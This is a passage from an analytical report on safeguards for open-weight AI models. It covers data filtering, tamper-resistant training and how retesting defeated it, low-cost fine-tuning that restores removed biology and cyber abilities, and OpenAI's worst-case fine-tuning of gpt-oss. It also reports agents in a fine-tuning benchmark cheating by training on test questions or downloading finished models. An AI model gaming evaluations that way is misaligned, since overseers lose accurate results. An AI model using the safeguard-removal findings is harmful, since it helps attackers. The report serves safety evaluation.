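Filtering can also remove single tokens instead of whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested this with medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous field. The largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a 7,000th of the computation, the reverse of a compute-equivalent gain. Removing whole documents reduced the equivalent computation by a factor of only about 30. The computation used to train the models varied by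 only about two orders of magnitude, so the figure of 7,000 probably depends on extrapolating below the smallest one. Still, the effect grew steadily with model size, and token filtering was ten times more robust to fine-tuning than a leading method of removing knowledge after training.

OpenAI also compared filtered and unfiltered models when it tested gpt-oss. The other published experiments on deliberately filtered language models used models much smaller than current ones, so it is uncertain how well the method would work on frontier models.

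### Information supplied in the prompt

A model that lacks a fact can still use it if it appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had another model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. When the prompt included the abstract, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one answered well. A scaffold with a search tool can supply such passages automatically.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could look up the answer directly, so the model would add little. This is a fair point about single facts, but human experts search their own field better than novices do, and Casper and colleagues suspect that the same may be true of models. They list testing this on complex, realistic tasks as an open problem. The abstract test does not settle it because its questions were meant to be trivial for anyone who had the abstract.

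Circuit breaking did stop models from using the supplied passages. This form of training, applied after pre-training, scrambles a model's internal signals when it processes harmful text. It worked well together with filtering, but combining fine-tuning with a supplied passage defeated every defence the researchers tried.

### Evo 2 and other biological models

For models that learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, the usual safeguard is to filter the training data. Evo 2 is an open model of DNA with versions of 7 and 40 billion parameters. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes plants, animals and people. They then compared the model's predictions with laboratory measurements of how mutations affect proteins from human viruses,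 and found no correlation.

Two groups fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version on viral data to see what abilities it would regain. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison with laboratory measurements, in which 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect ranking. Fine-tuning raised the average correlation from 0.034 to 0.164, close to the result for ESM 2, a protein model whose developers had not excluded viruses from the training data. The training took 28.9 hours on an H100 GPU, or about $116 at $4 an hour.

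A correlation of 0.164 is still weak, and Wei and colleagues say that the model's abilities remain limited and not readily exploitable. The model's improvement at predicting viral sequences carried over to close relatives of the viruses in the new data, but far less to more distant ones, so restoring a broad ability would take data from a wide range of viruses.

Evo 2 seems to have contained some of the signal before fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to Evo 2's internal activity, using several thousand laboratory measurements, and reached a correlation of 0.159 without fine-tuning Evo 2. But the same procedure reached about two thirds of that correlation with a Llama text model, which had not been trained on genome sequences, so much of the 0.159 must have come from the measurements rather than from anything Evo 2 had learned.

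Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, tested whether a fine-tuned Evo 2 could recognise mutations with a particular effect in a virus absent from all its training data. They scored it on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The original model scored at chance, the fine-tuned one scored 0.59, and an existing tool built for the task scored 0.8. Anyone who wanted only this ability would do better with the existing tool. The fine-tuned model might have scored higher if limited computing power had not forced the researchers to reduce the length of sequence it could handle.

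Neither group had an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so they could not tell how much capability the exclusion had removed or how much of it they had restored. Maiwald and colleagues avoided this problem by training matched protein models with and without viral data, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering made the models worse on viral proteins but barely changed their performance on other proteins, and the gap widened as the models grew.

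Fine-tuning on the excluded data then closed almost all of the gap. For the largest model, this cost between $47 and $79 and took less than 0.5% as many tokens as pre-training. The cost rose with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a real obstacle for much larger models. They needed a growing share of the original token count as models got bigger, but Rathi and Radford had found the opposite in language models, so the trend is too uncertain for a developer to rely on.

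The largest filtered model regained some ability without the missing data. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned it on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins only, its correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the original gap with the unfiltered model. The unfiltered model also improved with this training and stayed ahead.

All these tests measure prediction, and no one has established how a given score relates to danger. They do show that someone who has the data, most of which is public, can reverse the exclusion with few resources. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that this kind of filtering slows or deters adversaries but does not block them.

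### Training weights to resist change

Filtering has to happen before pre-training, which is expensive to repeat. Tamper-resistant training starts from a finished model instead. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) introduced TAR, the best-known early version.

TAR begins with unlearning. The developer trains the model so that text about the dangerous field produces random-looking internal signals, and its score in that field drops to the level of guessing. The developer then plays the attacker. The training program fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model to bring the ability back, measures how far the attempt succeeded, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would work less well. In simplified form, the goal is

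$$\min_w\; \mathbb{E}_a\big[R(a(w))\big]+\lambda D(w).$$

Here *a* is a simulated attack, *a(w)* the weights after it, *R* the ability the attack recovers, *D* the damage to ordinary performance, and λ the importance given to avoiding that damage. Training with this formula lowers the average result of the attacks that the developer thought to simulate, which is a weakness because effective capability depends on the best method that anyone finds.

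Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against 28 attacks, mostly variations on ordinary fine-tuning, and reported that it withstood most of them for up to 5,000 steps. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) reran three of the attacks on a protected version of Llama-3-8B. The model scored about 25% on WMDP-Bio before any attack. The TAR paper had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised the score to about 45%.

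Qi and colleagues used the original test program but ran each attack five times with different random seeds. The best run of every attack scored above 60%, close to Llama's score before TAR. A rise of 35 points on more than a thousand questions is too large to be due to chance, and an attacker can keep the best model.

Other small changes had similar effects. An earlier version of the protected model scored above 45% without fine-tuning when the testers put the questions in Llama's usual chat format and read the full answers. Fine-tuning the later version on text that the unlearning was not meant to affect also restored most of its score, so the knowledge had evidently stayed in the weights. Qi and colleagues suspect that TAR mainly made the first steps of fine-tuning unstable, since slightly different training settings removed most of the protection. TAR also lowered performance on a range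 of ordinary tasks, and the later version became oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

RepNoise, a related method meant to stop models from answering harmful requests, showed the same fragility. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples undid much of its effect.

Later research has reached largely similar conclusions. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues found that people could consistently undo existing methods within several hundred steps of fine-tuning. In October 2026 Maiwald and colleagues still called protecting open-weight models an unsolved problem, and rated strict filtering as the most resistant safeguard so far. They also described a newer method that confines dangerous knowledge to a small part of the network during pre-training. The developer deletes that part before release and can keep the complete model for trusted users.

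Better testing should at least make exaggerated claims less common. *TamperBench* (2026) provides a standard set of nine attacks and applies them to 21 open-weight models, some with added defences. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) has the more ambitious goal of stopping a released model from learning a chosen ability from new data. A method that did this could greatly limit later gains, because much of what outsiders add to old weights comes from data that did not exist at release. It would also have to withstand the kind of retesting that TAR failed.

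### What an attacker has to supply

The two approaches leave an attacker with different amounts of work. If a developer has only suppressed an ability, the weights still contain it, and almost any training that disturbs the suppression may bring it back. The password-locked models described earlier behaved similarly, often recovering a hidden skill after a single demonstration.

If the model never learned the material, the attacker has to supply it and train for long enough to teach it. At the model sizes tested so far, the computing cost only about $50 to $120 in the examples above, so the protection depends mainly on how hard the data is to collect. Much of the text that a filter removes came from public sources, and others can usually still get it. Filtering therefore gives little protection against a competent attacker who needs viral sequences, which are in public databases, but more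 when an expert has to select the material from scattered technical writing. An attacker could also download a similar model trained on unfiltered data, if one exists.

Filtering is therefore worth doing where it has few downsides. It makes one kind of later gain harder to achieve, but it does not permanently limit what the model can do.

### Why coding ability is different

The successful experiments removed knowledge of a particular subject. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for such knowledge because precise facts come from a small share of the training documents. Other researchers have had less success filtering out toxic text, perhaps because producing it requires no special knowledge.

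Models learn programming from enormous amounts of code, rather than a small set of documents, and then from practice on tasks with automatic checks. A developer who removed enough of this training to make a model bad at finding security flaws would probably also make it bad at reading code and fixing ordinary bugs, which is what most customers want it for. Weights that resisted further training in programming would be equally unwelcome, since they would prevent work like Cursor's on Kimi K2.5.

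A developer could still leave narrower material, such as write-ups of hacking competitions, out of the training data, which might weaken a model at first. But the write-ups are public, so outsiders can fine-tune on them later, as the Amazon projects did. A model can also train on its own successes, without any write-ups, as Gemma 4 31B did.

Better coding agents can also make it easier to remove the safeguards on open biological models. Fine-tuning a biological model takes some skill in machine learning, which many people who might misuse it lack, and a better coding agent can do more of the work for them. GovAI lists help from language models as one way people could remove these safeguards.

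## Why old weights keep improving, and when newer models overtake them

The best later fine-tune of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored about three times as high on SWE-bench Verified as an early one, helped by better teacher models, more training tasks and better training methods. People working on other old models can use the same advances.

### Better teachers, shared methods and cheaper computation

Distillation works best with a teacher model that can already solve the practice tasks, and newer releases provide better teachers at lower prices. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports that DeepSeek's open V4-Pro did about as well on short cybersecurity tasks as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model five months older. On tasks that both models solved every time, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. At those prices, 10,000 records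 of solved tasks would cost $2,800 from V4-Pro and $125,000 from Opus 4.5.

Cheaper computation also helps people who never train anything, because the same budget buys more attempts at each task.

Training methods spread because people publish them, often with the data and practice environments. In Microsoft's ThinkingBox, an agent carries out tasks that change a database, and a program checks whether the database ends up in the right state. Microsoft used that check as the reward for reinforcement learning, which raised Qwen3.8-27B's average success rate from 51.7% to 60.8% and the number of tasks it solved on all 20 attempts from 38 to 107 (Jaloza, 2026, *ThinkingBox*). Microsoft also published the training software, so other groups can use it on other models, including older ones.

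### AI agents that do the fine-tuning

All these methods still need someone who knows how to fine-tune a model, and AI agents are starting to do that work. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measures how well they do it. Each agent gets a small pre-trained model, one H100 GPU and internet access, and has ten hours to improve the model's score on one benchmark. It gets no starter code, training data or advice. A full test takes 28 runs, one for each pairing of four models (1.7 to 4 billion parameters) with seven benchmarks, which cover mathematics, science, Python, function calling (writing a correct command for a tool), creative writing and health advice.

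In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to make Gemma-3-4B better at Python. Opus started training the model on about 203,000 examples, but the job timed out 38% of the way through. Opus then cut the data to 20,000 examples, trained again, fixed an error that stopped the new model from loading, and used the remaining time for a longer run on 30,000 examples. The model's score rose from 0% to 37.3%. Opus cost $4.62 to run, and renting the GPU for ten hours costs up to about $30.

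The overall score is a weighted average. Each benchmark's weight is inversely proportional to the gain that the developers' own post-training made on it. Let *b* be the pre-trained models' score on a benchmark, *o* the official versions' score and *s* the score after the agent's training, with capital letters for the weighted averages. The weights then give

$$\frac{S-B}{O-B}=\frac{1}{7}\sum_{i=1}^{7}\frac{s_i-b_i}{o_i-b_i}.$$

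The overall score therefore converts to the average share of the developers' improvement that the agent reproduced. The table combines results from Rank and colleagues with later ones from *TrainExplorer* (2026), a paper on a scaffold for this kind of work.

| Who improved the models | Overall score | Share of the developers' improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 7.5% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 9.9% | 5% |
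| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 17.1% | 22% |
| Nobody, but with solved examples in the prompt | 18.1% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 23.2% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (mid-2026) | 36.2% | 66% |
| GLM-5.2 in the TrainExplorer scaffold (November 2026) | 39.0% | 72% |
| The developers | 51.1% | 100% |

Part of this progress came from scaffolds. GLM-5.2 scored 31.7% in Claude Code. TrainExplorer gave it a library of more than 300 research papers to plan from and had it change one part of the training at a time, so it could tell which changes helped. An older model, GLM-4.7, scored 7.5% in an ordinary coding scaffold in March, which means it achieved nothing overall, but it reached 33.4% with a tool for generating training data. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) generates practice tasks so that developers can train an agent's weights to make it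 better at post-training models.

GLM-4.7 and GLM-5.2 are open-weight models, so a person could run the whole process privately, and no company could refuse or notice.

The 72% overstates what agents could add to a released model. The agents started from pre-trained models because the rules forbade them to use the official versions, which anyone who wanted the best result would start from. Even without training, putting solved examples in the prompt brings 24%. Agents also test their models on the target benchmark and keep the best one, so the scores include some luck. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or downloading a finished model. Rank and colleagues used a language model to detect cheating and gave any run it caught the untrained model's score.

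Agents did best on narrow skills. In the TrainExplorer results, the models they trained averaged 92.0% on function calling, compared with 85.0% for the official versions, but scored far lower in competition mathematics (11.4% against 29.2%) and creative writing (34.7% against 70.2%). The official versions have to do everything reasonably well, while an agent in this test can sacrifice all of a model's other abilities to raise one score. Ten hours on one GPU would also achieve much less with a model of 100 billion parameters.

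### Improving an old model or downloading a new one

There is a good argument that improving old weights doesn't matter much. By the time someone has improved an old model, a newer one usually does better with no effort from the user. The new model is free to download and good at many things. If it served as the teacher, anyone with enough hardware could have used it directly instead of distilling it into an older model. Most methods that improve old weights will also improve new ones, which is presumably why Cursor compared only recent models when it chose a starting point for Composer 2. On this view, the most capable open system at any date will be built on recent weights.

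In symbols, let *W(t)* be the set of all models whose weights are public at date *t*. The most that anyone can do with open weights is then

$$C(t)=\max_{w \in W(t)} E(w,t),$$

where *E* is effective capability, as before. Improving an old model raises *C* only if that model overtakes every newer one.

The argument can be tested by comparing improved old models with unmodified ones from about the same time.

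| Improved older model | Test | Score | Unmodified newer model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, as revised in March 2025 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 136.2 | Llama 4 Maverick (April 2025) | 133.5 |
| SWE-Master (February 2026) | SWE-bench Verified | 61.4% | MiniMax M2.5 (February 2026) | 74.2% |
| VibeThinker-3B (June 2026) | 2026 AIME | 94.3% | Qwen3.5-4B | 84.0% |
| VibeThinker-3B (June 2026) | GPQA | 70.2% | Qwen3.5-4B | 76.2% |
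| OpenAegis (2026) | CyberGym | 58.1% | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 43.3% |

SWE-Master was the product of more than a year of work by many groups on one set of weights, but MiniMax M2.5, released in the same month, beat it by 13 points. MiniMax M2.5 is much larger, but size doesn't fully explain the gap. In Red Hat's tests, the newer Qwen3.6-27B, which is slightly smaller than SWE-Master, scored 69.4% without any outside training.

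DeepSeek-V3 is the best counterexample. The original version, released in December 2024, scored 132.3 on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. The March 2025 revision scored higher than Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B, both released in April, and Kimi K2 (134.8), released in July. A May version of R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built on the same pre-trained weights, reached 139.6. These gains show that the weights had a lot of room for improvement, but they are weaker evidence of what outsiders could have done, because DeepSeek used its own data and a large budget.

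VibeThinker-3B and OpenAegis are both specialists. VibeThinker lost on scientific knowledge, and the training for OpenAegis closely resembled its test.

Newer models usually overtake improved older ones for general use and for popular skills such as programming, where every developer is competing, but an improved older model can still be better at narrower skills. The gains from new releases and from later improvements also add up, because people will apply the methods they developed on old weights to each new release.

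### How far open models trail closed ones

How quickly open models replace one another depends partly on how soon their developers catch up with the leading closed models. AISI compared open and closed models on 70 short cybersecurity tasks, with five attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The open model GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. On "The Last Ones", the 32-step network exercise, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such exercises.

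Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, and AISI tested it with CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) puts it above GLM-5.2 but well below the best American models. On the network exercise, the leading American models reached step 28.5 on average, compared with step 17 for Kimi K3. The two most reliable American models finished six and seven of their ten runs, while Kimi K3 finished one. On ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the benchmark's most serious milestone, which the leading models reached on 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

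General benchmarks tend to show a smaller gap. Epoch AI estimates that the best open models trail by an average of three months, or about 7 points on its index, although its data runs only to October 2025. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) measured how long open models took to match the closed model that began each period of progress. R1's May 2025 version matched o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, after 8.5 months. In the current period, which centers on agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six.

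Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time to catch up halves with each period. This is a strong conclusion to draw from three periods whose boundaries they chose themselves. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on their set of benchmarks, yet they still prefer Fable for their daily work. They point out that developers can easily raise scores on public benchmarks by building training environments that resemble the tests. The true lag on unfamiliar work is probably longer than these benchmarks suggest.

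A lag measured in months can also hide a large difference in ability when the leading models have just improved sharply. AISI warned that its lag of 4 to 7 months did not predict how soon open models would match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that had made some of the largest advances it had seen. The leading closed models have since moved further ahead on ExploitBench. In September, OpenAI reported scores of 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 100% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 32% for Kimi K3 in July, though OpenAI's settings may have differed from those of the government testers. The leading closed models were much closer together that autumn on Epoch AI's general index than on ExploitBench. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives index scores of 166 for Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

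### Whether these tests underrate open models

AISI wrote that its set-up "likely slightly underestimates" what open models can do, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them. The dispute is over whether the underestimate is only slight. If tests underrate open models, the lag looks longer than it is, and defenders have less time to prepare than they think.

One reason for doubt is that a model's score depends partly on its scaffold. Ghosh, Burtenshaw and colleagues (2026), in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation*, cite an audit of Terminal-Bench in which changing only the scaffold lowered an OpenAI model's accuracy by up to 29.9 points. The difference shrank when the testers allowed more time per task. In their own test, on fitting curves to laboratory measurements, gpt-oss-120b failed 13 times. In 11 of those runs it never produced the results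 file, and in the other two its fit was wrong. A scaffold that required the file might have prevented some of the 11 failures, although failing to save the results is also a real weakness in the model.

Token limits could also hold back models that reason at great length. Each run of the network exercise was limited to 100 million tokens, and rereading could use up much of that if the count includes the whole conversation again at every turn. SWE-Master, for example, read about 170 tokens for every one it wrote. But AISI has good evidence that the limit didn't matter much for the short tasks. When it repeated the comparison on its full set of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens per task, each open model still matched the same closed ones.

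AISI has published no such check for the network exercise. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, and AISI could not tell whether the model lacked security skill or lost track of a long task. If it lost track, more tokens alone might not have helped, but a scaffold that condensed the history might have, as it did for OpenAegis.

Equal token limits also favour expensive models in a comparison of what attackers could do with the same budget. At advertised prices, a full run cost about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could therefore run V4-Pro about 71 times, which greatly improves the chance of success if the target can be reset between attempts.

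Hosting is a further problem. Closed models run on servers that their developers set up or supervise, but testers often run open models through other companies, as AISI did. A host might compress the weights, cut answers short or garble the message format without the testers noticing. The Kimi K3 assessment first appeared on 23 July, four days before the planned release of the weights. Because of how the model was hosted, AISI and CAISI ran only some of their tests, and Kimi K3's overall cyber rating rests on ExploitBench alone. Cloutier and colleagues took more care, running each open model with its developer's recommended settings and software from the time of its release.

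A poor set-up can also lower closed models' scores, so better elicitation would raise some of those too. The estimate of 4 to 7 months is probably somewhat too long, particularly for the network exercise, but elicitation probably doesn't explain all of Kimi K3's shortfall. Kimi K3 trails GPT-5.6 Sol by about 46 points on ExploitBench, more than the 36-point difference between gpt-oss-120b's scores in its worst and best scaffolds.

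All these comparisons use models as released, apart from the scaffold, so they estimate how far behind an open model is on the day it comes out, before anyone else has fine-tuned it. GLM-5.1's 25-point lead over GLM-5 on CyberGym suggests that a few months of further training can improve a model as much as a new generation does.

### When improving old weights still matters

Old weights would matter most if new open releases stopped, either because governments restricted them or because developers kept their best models closed. *W(t)* would then stay fixed while methods kept improving. Closed models could still serve as teachers for anyone with access to them, and agents could still do the fine-tuning. Progress would probably be slower, since most of the large gains described so far relied on newer open teachers. But SA-SWE-32B gained 15 points on SWE-bench Verified from reinforcement learning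 alone, without a teacher. Existing open models could therefore keep improving after a ban on new releases, and the newest ones at the time of the ban would be the most important to monitor.

Another reason to keep working on an old model is that it may run on cheap hardware. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion parameters and needs a server with several GPUs, while VibeThinker-3B can run on an ordinary laptop. Someone limited to a laptop therefore only needs to compare small models with each other. But new small models also keep arriving. Qwen3.8-27B scored up to 94.0% on SWE-bench Verified, far above any score outsiders have achieved with the 32-billion-parameter model from 2024.

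Some people also keep an old model because they have already built on it. AISI says one benefit of open weights is that no provider can change or withdraw them once they are in use. A company that has tested one version thoroughly may prefer to add a better scaffold or a new adapter rather than start again with a newer model.

The last case is a narrow skill that newer releases lack. Developers compete on programming and mathematics, so a better model for those usually arrives within a few months. Waiting is less likely to help with a skill that few customers want or that developers deliberately leave out, such as predicting the behaviour of human viruses. If every new release excludes the same material, someone who wants that skill has to add it, and an old model may be good enough to start from.

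## Worst-case fine-tuning before release: the gpt-oss test

A developer can estimate how dangerous an open-weight model could become by trying to make it dangerous before release. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b, which it released in August 2025. Its researchers trained the model to be as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity, tested it, and used the scores to help decide whether to publish the weights. OpenAI calls this method malicious fine-tuning, though a more neutral name is worst-case fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI contrast it with how Google and Meta assessed Gemma and Llama 3 for release, which was to estimate possible harm from how often the models refused unsafe requests. Refusal rates describe only the official version of a model, and an attacker can change that version.

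OpenAI tested whether fine-tuning could bring gpt-oss to the High capability level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. A model with High capability in biology could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The framework also covers AI that speeds up AI research, but OpenAI did no worst-case fine-tuning for that category. It judged that the model was clearly below High, and thought that ordinary training on software and research tasks had already brought out most of the model's ability.

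### The assumed attacker

OpenAI assumed an attacker who had expert knowledge of machine learning, good reinforcement learning software, and at least $1 million for computing, and who could collect specialist data. This attacker could retrain gpt-oss at length but could not build a model of the same quality from scratch. At $2 per GPU-hour, $1 million buys 500,000 hours, about a quarter of the hours OpenAI used to train the original model. OpenAI did not publish what its own fine-tuning runs cost.

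In some respects OpenAI was a stronger attacker than the one it described. It used the reinforcement learning software behind its own reasoning models and data it had built with biosecurity specialists, and it ran gpt-oss at the highest reasoning level throughout. Besides the versions specialised in biology and security, it tested one changed only so that it no longer refused requests, which helps to distinguish what the model refuses to do from what it is unable to do.

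### Biology

For biology, OpenAI trained the model to use a web browser, alternating between reasoning and reading pages. The official gpt-oss can already browse, but OpenAI had found with earlier models that browsing substantially raised biology scores, so it trained this skill further. The training data came from public datasets, OpenAI's private datasets, and the browsing tasks used to train Deep Research, its tool for writing research reports. Early experiments showed that the model was furthest behind human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, so OpenAI generated extra training data for that.

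Scores on many of the biology tests rose substantially during training. The table compares the fine-tuned model with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below High, and with scientists with doctorates in relevant fields.

| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological risk | Lower | Above the expert baseline of 20% |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | One point higher | Above 63% (the 80th percentile), below 80% (the experts' most common answers) |
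| ProtocolQA, 108 questions on errors in published protocols | Lower | Below the median expert's 42% |
| TroubleshootingBench, errors in 52 unpublished protocols | Lower | Below 36.4% (the 80th percentile) |

In the model card that OpenAI published with the weights, o3 scores highest on the multiple-choice test as well. Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of gpt-oss, while the model card covers the released version, so a one-point difference means little.

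SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risk, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3, and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser. In SecureBio's wider assessment, which included manual testing, the model fell short of o3 in reliability and depth.

Other open models performed nearly as well as the fine-tuned gpt-oss. Kimi K2 matched it on the multiple-choice questions, and R1 scored slightly lower on ProtocolQA. On the long written answers, Kimi K2, R1 and Qwen3 Thinking were all within the margin of error. Gpt-oss was clearly ahead of all three only on TroubleshootingBench, where it led even before the extra training. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out while OpenAI was still running its study, so the open models available for comparison improved within weeks.

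OpenAI also checked whether limiting the model's biology data had reduced its ability in biology. It had filtered hazardous material out of the pre-training data and, separately, cut several biology datasets by about half. It compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model that had similar scores on general tests but was trained without the same cut. With refusals removed from both, gpt-oss did as well in biology as its general ability would predict. Wallace and colleagues conclude that the filtering brought no easy safety benefit, but that an attacker might also gain little, at least quickly, from further training on biology text.

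The second conclusion is weaker because the comparison tested a reduction in biology data, and a model may learn most of what a large collection contains from half of it. The comparison provides little evidence about the effect of removing hazardous documents entirely, as OpenAI did. Wallace and colleagues list restoring those documents as something that might raise the model's ability, but they did not try it.

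### Cybersecurity

OpenAI trained the security version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges of high-school, university and unclassified difficulty, giving it a terminal with standard security tools and a web browser. OpenAI blocked every site where it found solutions. It used the Cybench challenges to decide when to stop training and kept a separate set of professional challenges for the final test.

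The fine-tuned model scored slightly higher than the original on the professional challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error. According to the model card, it scored three points below o3. The harder test used five simulated networks, four easy and one of medium difficulty, in which a model has to chain several steps into a complete attack. Neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss completed an attack on any of them unaided. The paper mentions some successes in runs where the model received a rough plan, but according to the model card there were none.

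A score of zero is informative only after enough attempts. The model card reports 30 runs on each of the five networks. If all five were equally hard, 150 failures would make a success rate above 2% unlikely, but a rate of 1% would produce no successes about a fifth of the time. The difference between 0% and 1% hardly matters to someone with a single try at a live network.

OpenAI then tried other ways to raise the security scores. It fine-tuned gpt-oss on records of successful attempts by an early version of o3, and on the same records after gpt-oss had reworded them. It also built a scaffold in which the model proposed several actions at each step and chose among them. None of these methods added more than four points or would have brought gpt-oss level with o3.

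Repeated attempts looked more promising. To estimate how far they could go, Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve of this form to the scores on the professional challenges:

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}.$$

Here *p* is the chance of success on one attempt, and α adjusts for the model's tendency to fail in the same way each time. From the fitted curve, the researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the challenges. Those attempts would count as 367 independent ones if α were 1, but as only about 19 if α were 0.5, a value chosen here for illustration.

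They call this estimate naive, and it could be too high or too low. OpenAI normally ran 16 attempts at each challenge, so 367 is probably far outside the range of the data. The formula also assumes that success eventually approaches 100%, which won't happen if the model can't solve some of the challenges. But it treats the scaffold and the weights as fixed, and improving either could lower the number. Wallace and colleagues think that a well-funded group could afford this many attempts when searching open-source code for flaws, but that needing so many would deter anyone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

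### Why biology improved and security did not

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gain to removing the model's refusals and giving it a browser. Neither could help much in security. The original gpt-oss never refused a task in the security tests. Even after training with a browser, the model did not try to use it 74% of the time, and it found something useful by browsing only 4% of the time. Browsing presumably helps more in biology because an obscure fact can settle a question, while a security challenge mostly requires working through an unfamiliar program.

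Most of the model's remaining failures on security tasks were general mistakes. It misjudged time limits, waited on slow commands, made malformed tool calls, ignored hints, and abandoned promising approaches too early. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to work as an agent, so Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that training on 264 more challenges made little difference.

This explanation is convincing, but it makes both results less reassuring. If most of the biology gain came from ending refusals and adding a search tool, an attacker could get a good part of it without a seven-figure budget. A better scaffold could plausibly correct several of the security failures, for example by stopping slow commands or keeping a list of approaches to return to. In the later experiments with self-revising scaffolds, four open models gained far more from such changes than from the same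 number of plain attempts.

Distillation probably failed for a simpler reason. The teacher was a forerunner of o3, and o3 itself scored only three points higher than the fine-tuned gpt-oss on professional challenges. The records also came from the easier sets. A model can learn little from a barely better teacher demonstrating tasks it can mostly do already. OpenAI could not have used a much stronger teacher, because few were available in mid-2025. The 2026 OpenAegis project nearly doubled a Qwen model's score at triggering known flaws, but it used a teacher that did not exist when OpenAI ran its test.

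### What the test left out

OpenAI acknowledged most of the gaps. Its scaffolds were basic, with one agent using a terminal or a browser. Earlier research had found that splitting the work among several agents could help. The training sets were small and uneven. For example, they covered cryptography puzzles well but contained no previously unknown flaws from real software. In the model card, OpenAI describes the security scores as probable lower bounds and says better scaffolds or elicitation could raise them substantially.

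The comparison with rival open models was also uneven, because OpenAI fine-tuned only its own model. It tried to allow for this by including Perplexity's research product, which appears to combine R1 with a search tool. Fine-tuning would probably have improved the rivals too, so the comparison probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what was already available. This bias does not weaken OpenAI's claim that the release added little, and it does not affect the comparison with the High threshold.

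Using o3 for that comparison creates a different problem. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes o3 as close to the High threshold in biology. A fine-tuned gpt-oss that roughly matches o3 is therefore also fairly close, and a modest later improvement might be enough to reach the threshold. The size of the improvement needed depends on where OpenAI sets it.

### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to examine its method before the release. They read an early draft, a description of the training data, and records from a trial run of the same fine-tuning on o4-mini. OpenAI limited METR to recommendations OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. It reports that it removed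 one reference to the confidential draft at OpenAI's request but did not change its conclusions.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA because it was the only one of the four biology tests OpenAI was then using on which o3 had not beaten the expert baseline. A model's score on it therefore seemed likely to decide whether OpenAI rated the model High. An earlier version of the test had also overstated performance. OpenAI corrected the test, reran all the models, added the practice material on protocol errors, and created TroubleshootingBench, a second test of the same skill with unpublished questions.

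These changes were worth making because the finding that gpt-oss fell short of High would otherwise have depended heavily on a single test of 108 questions based on published protocols. Still, the reviewers had seen trial results from a different model and had no time to propose anything that would take a month.

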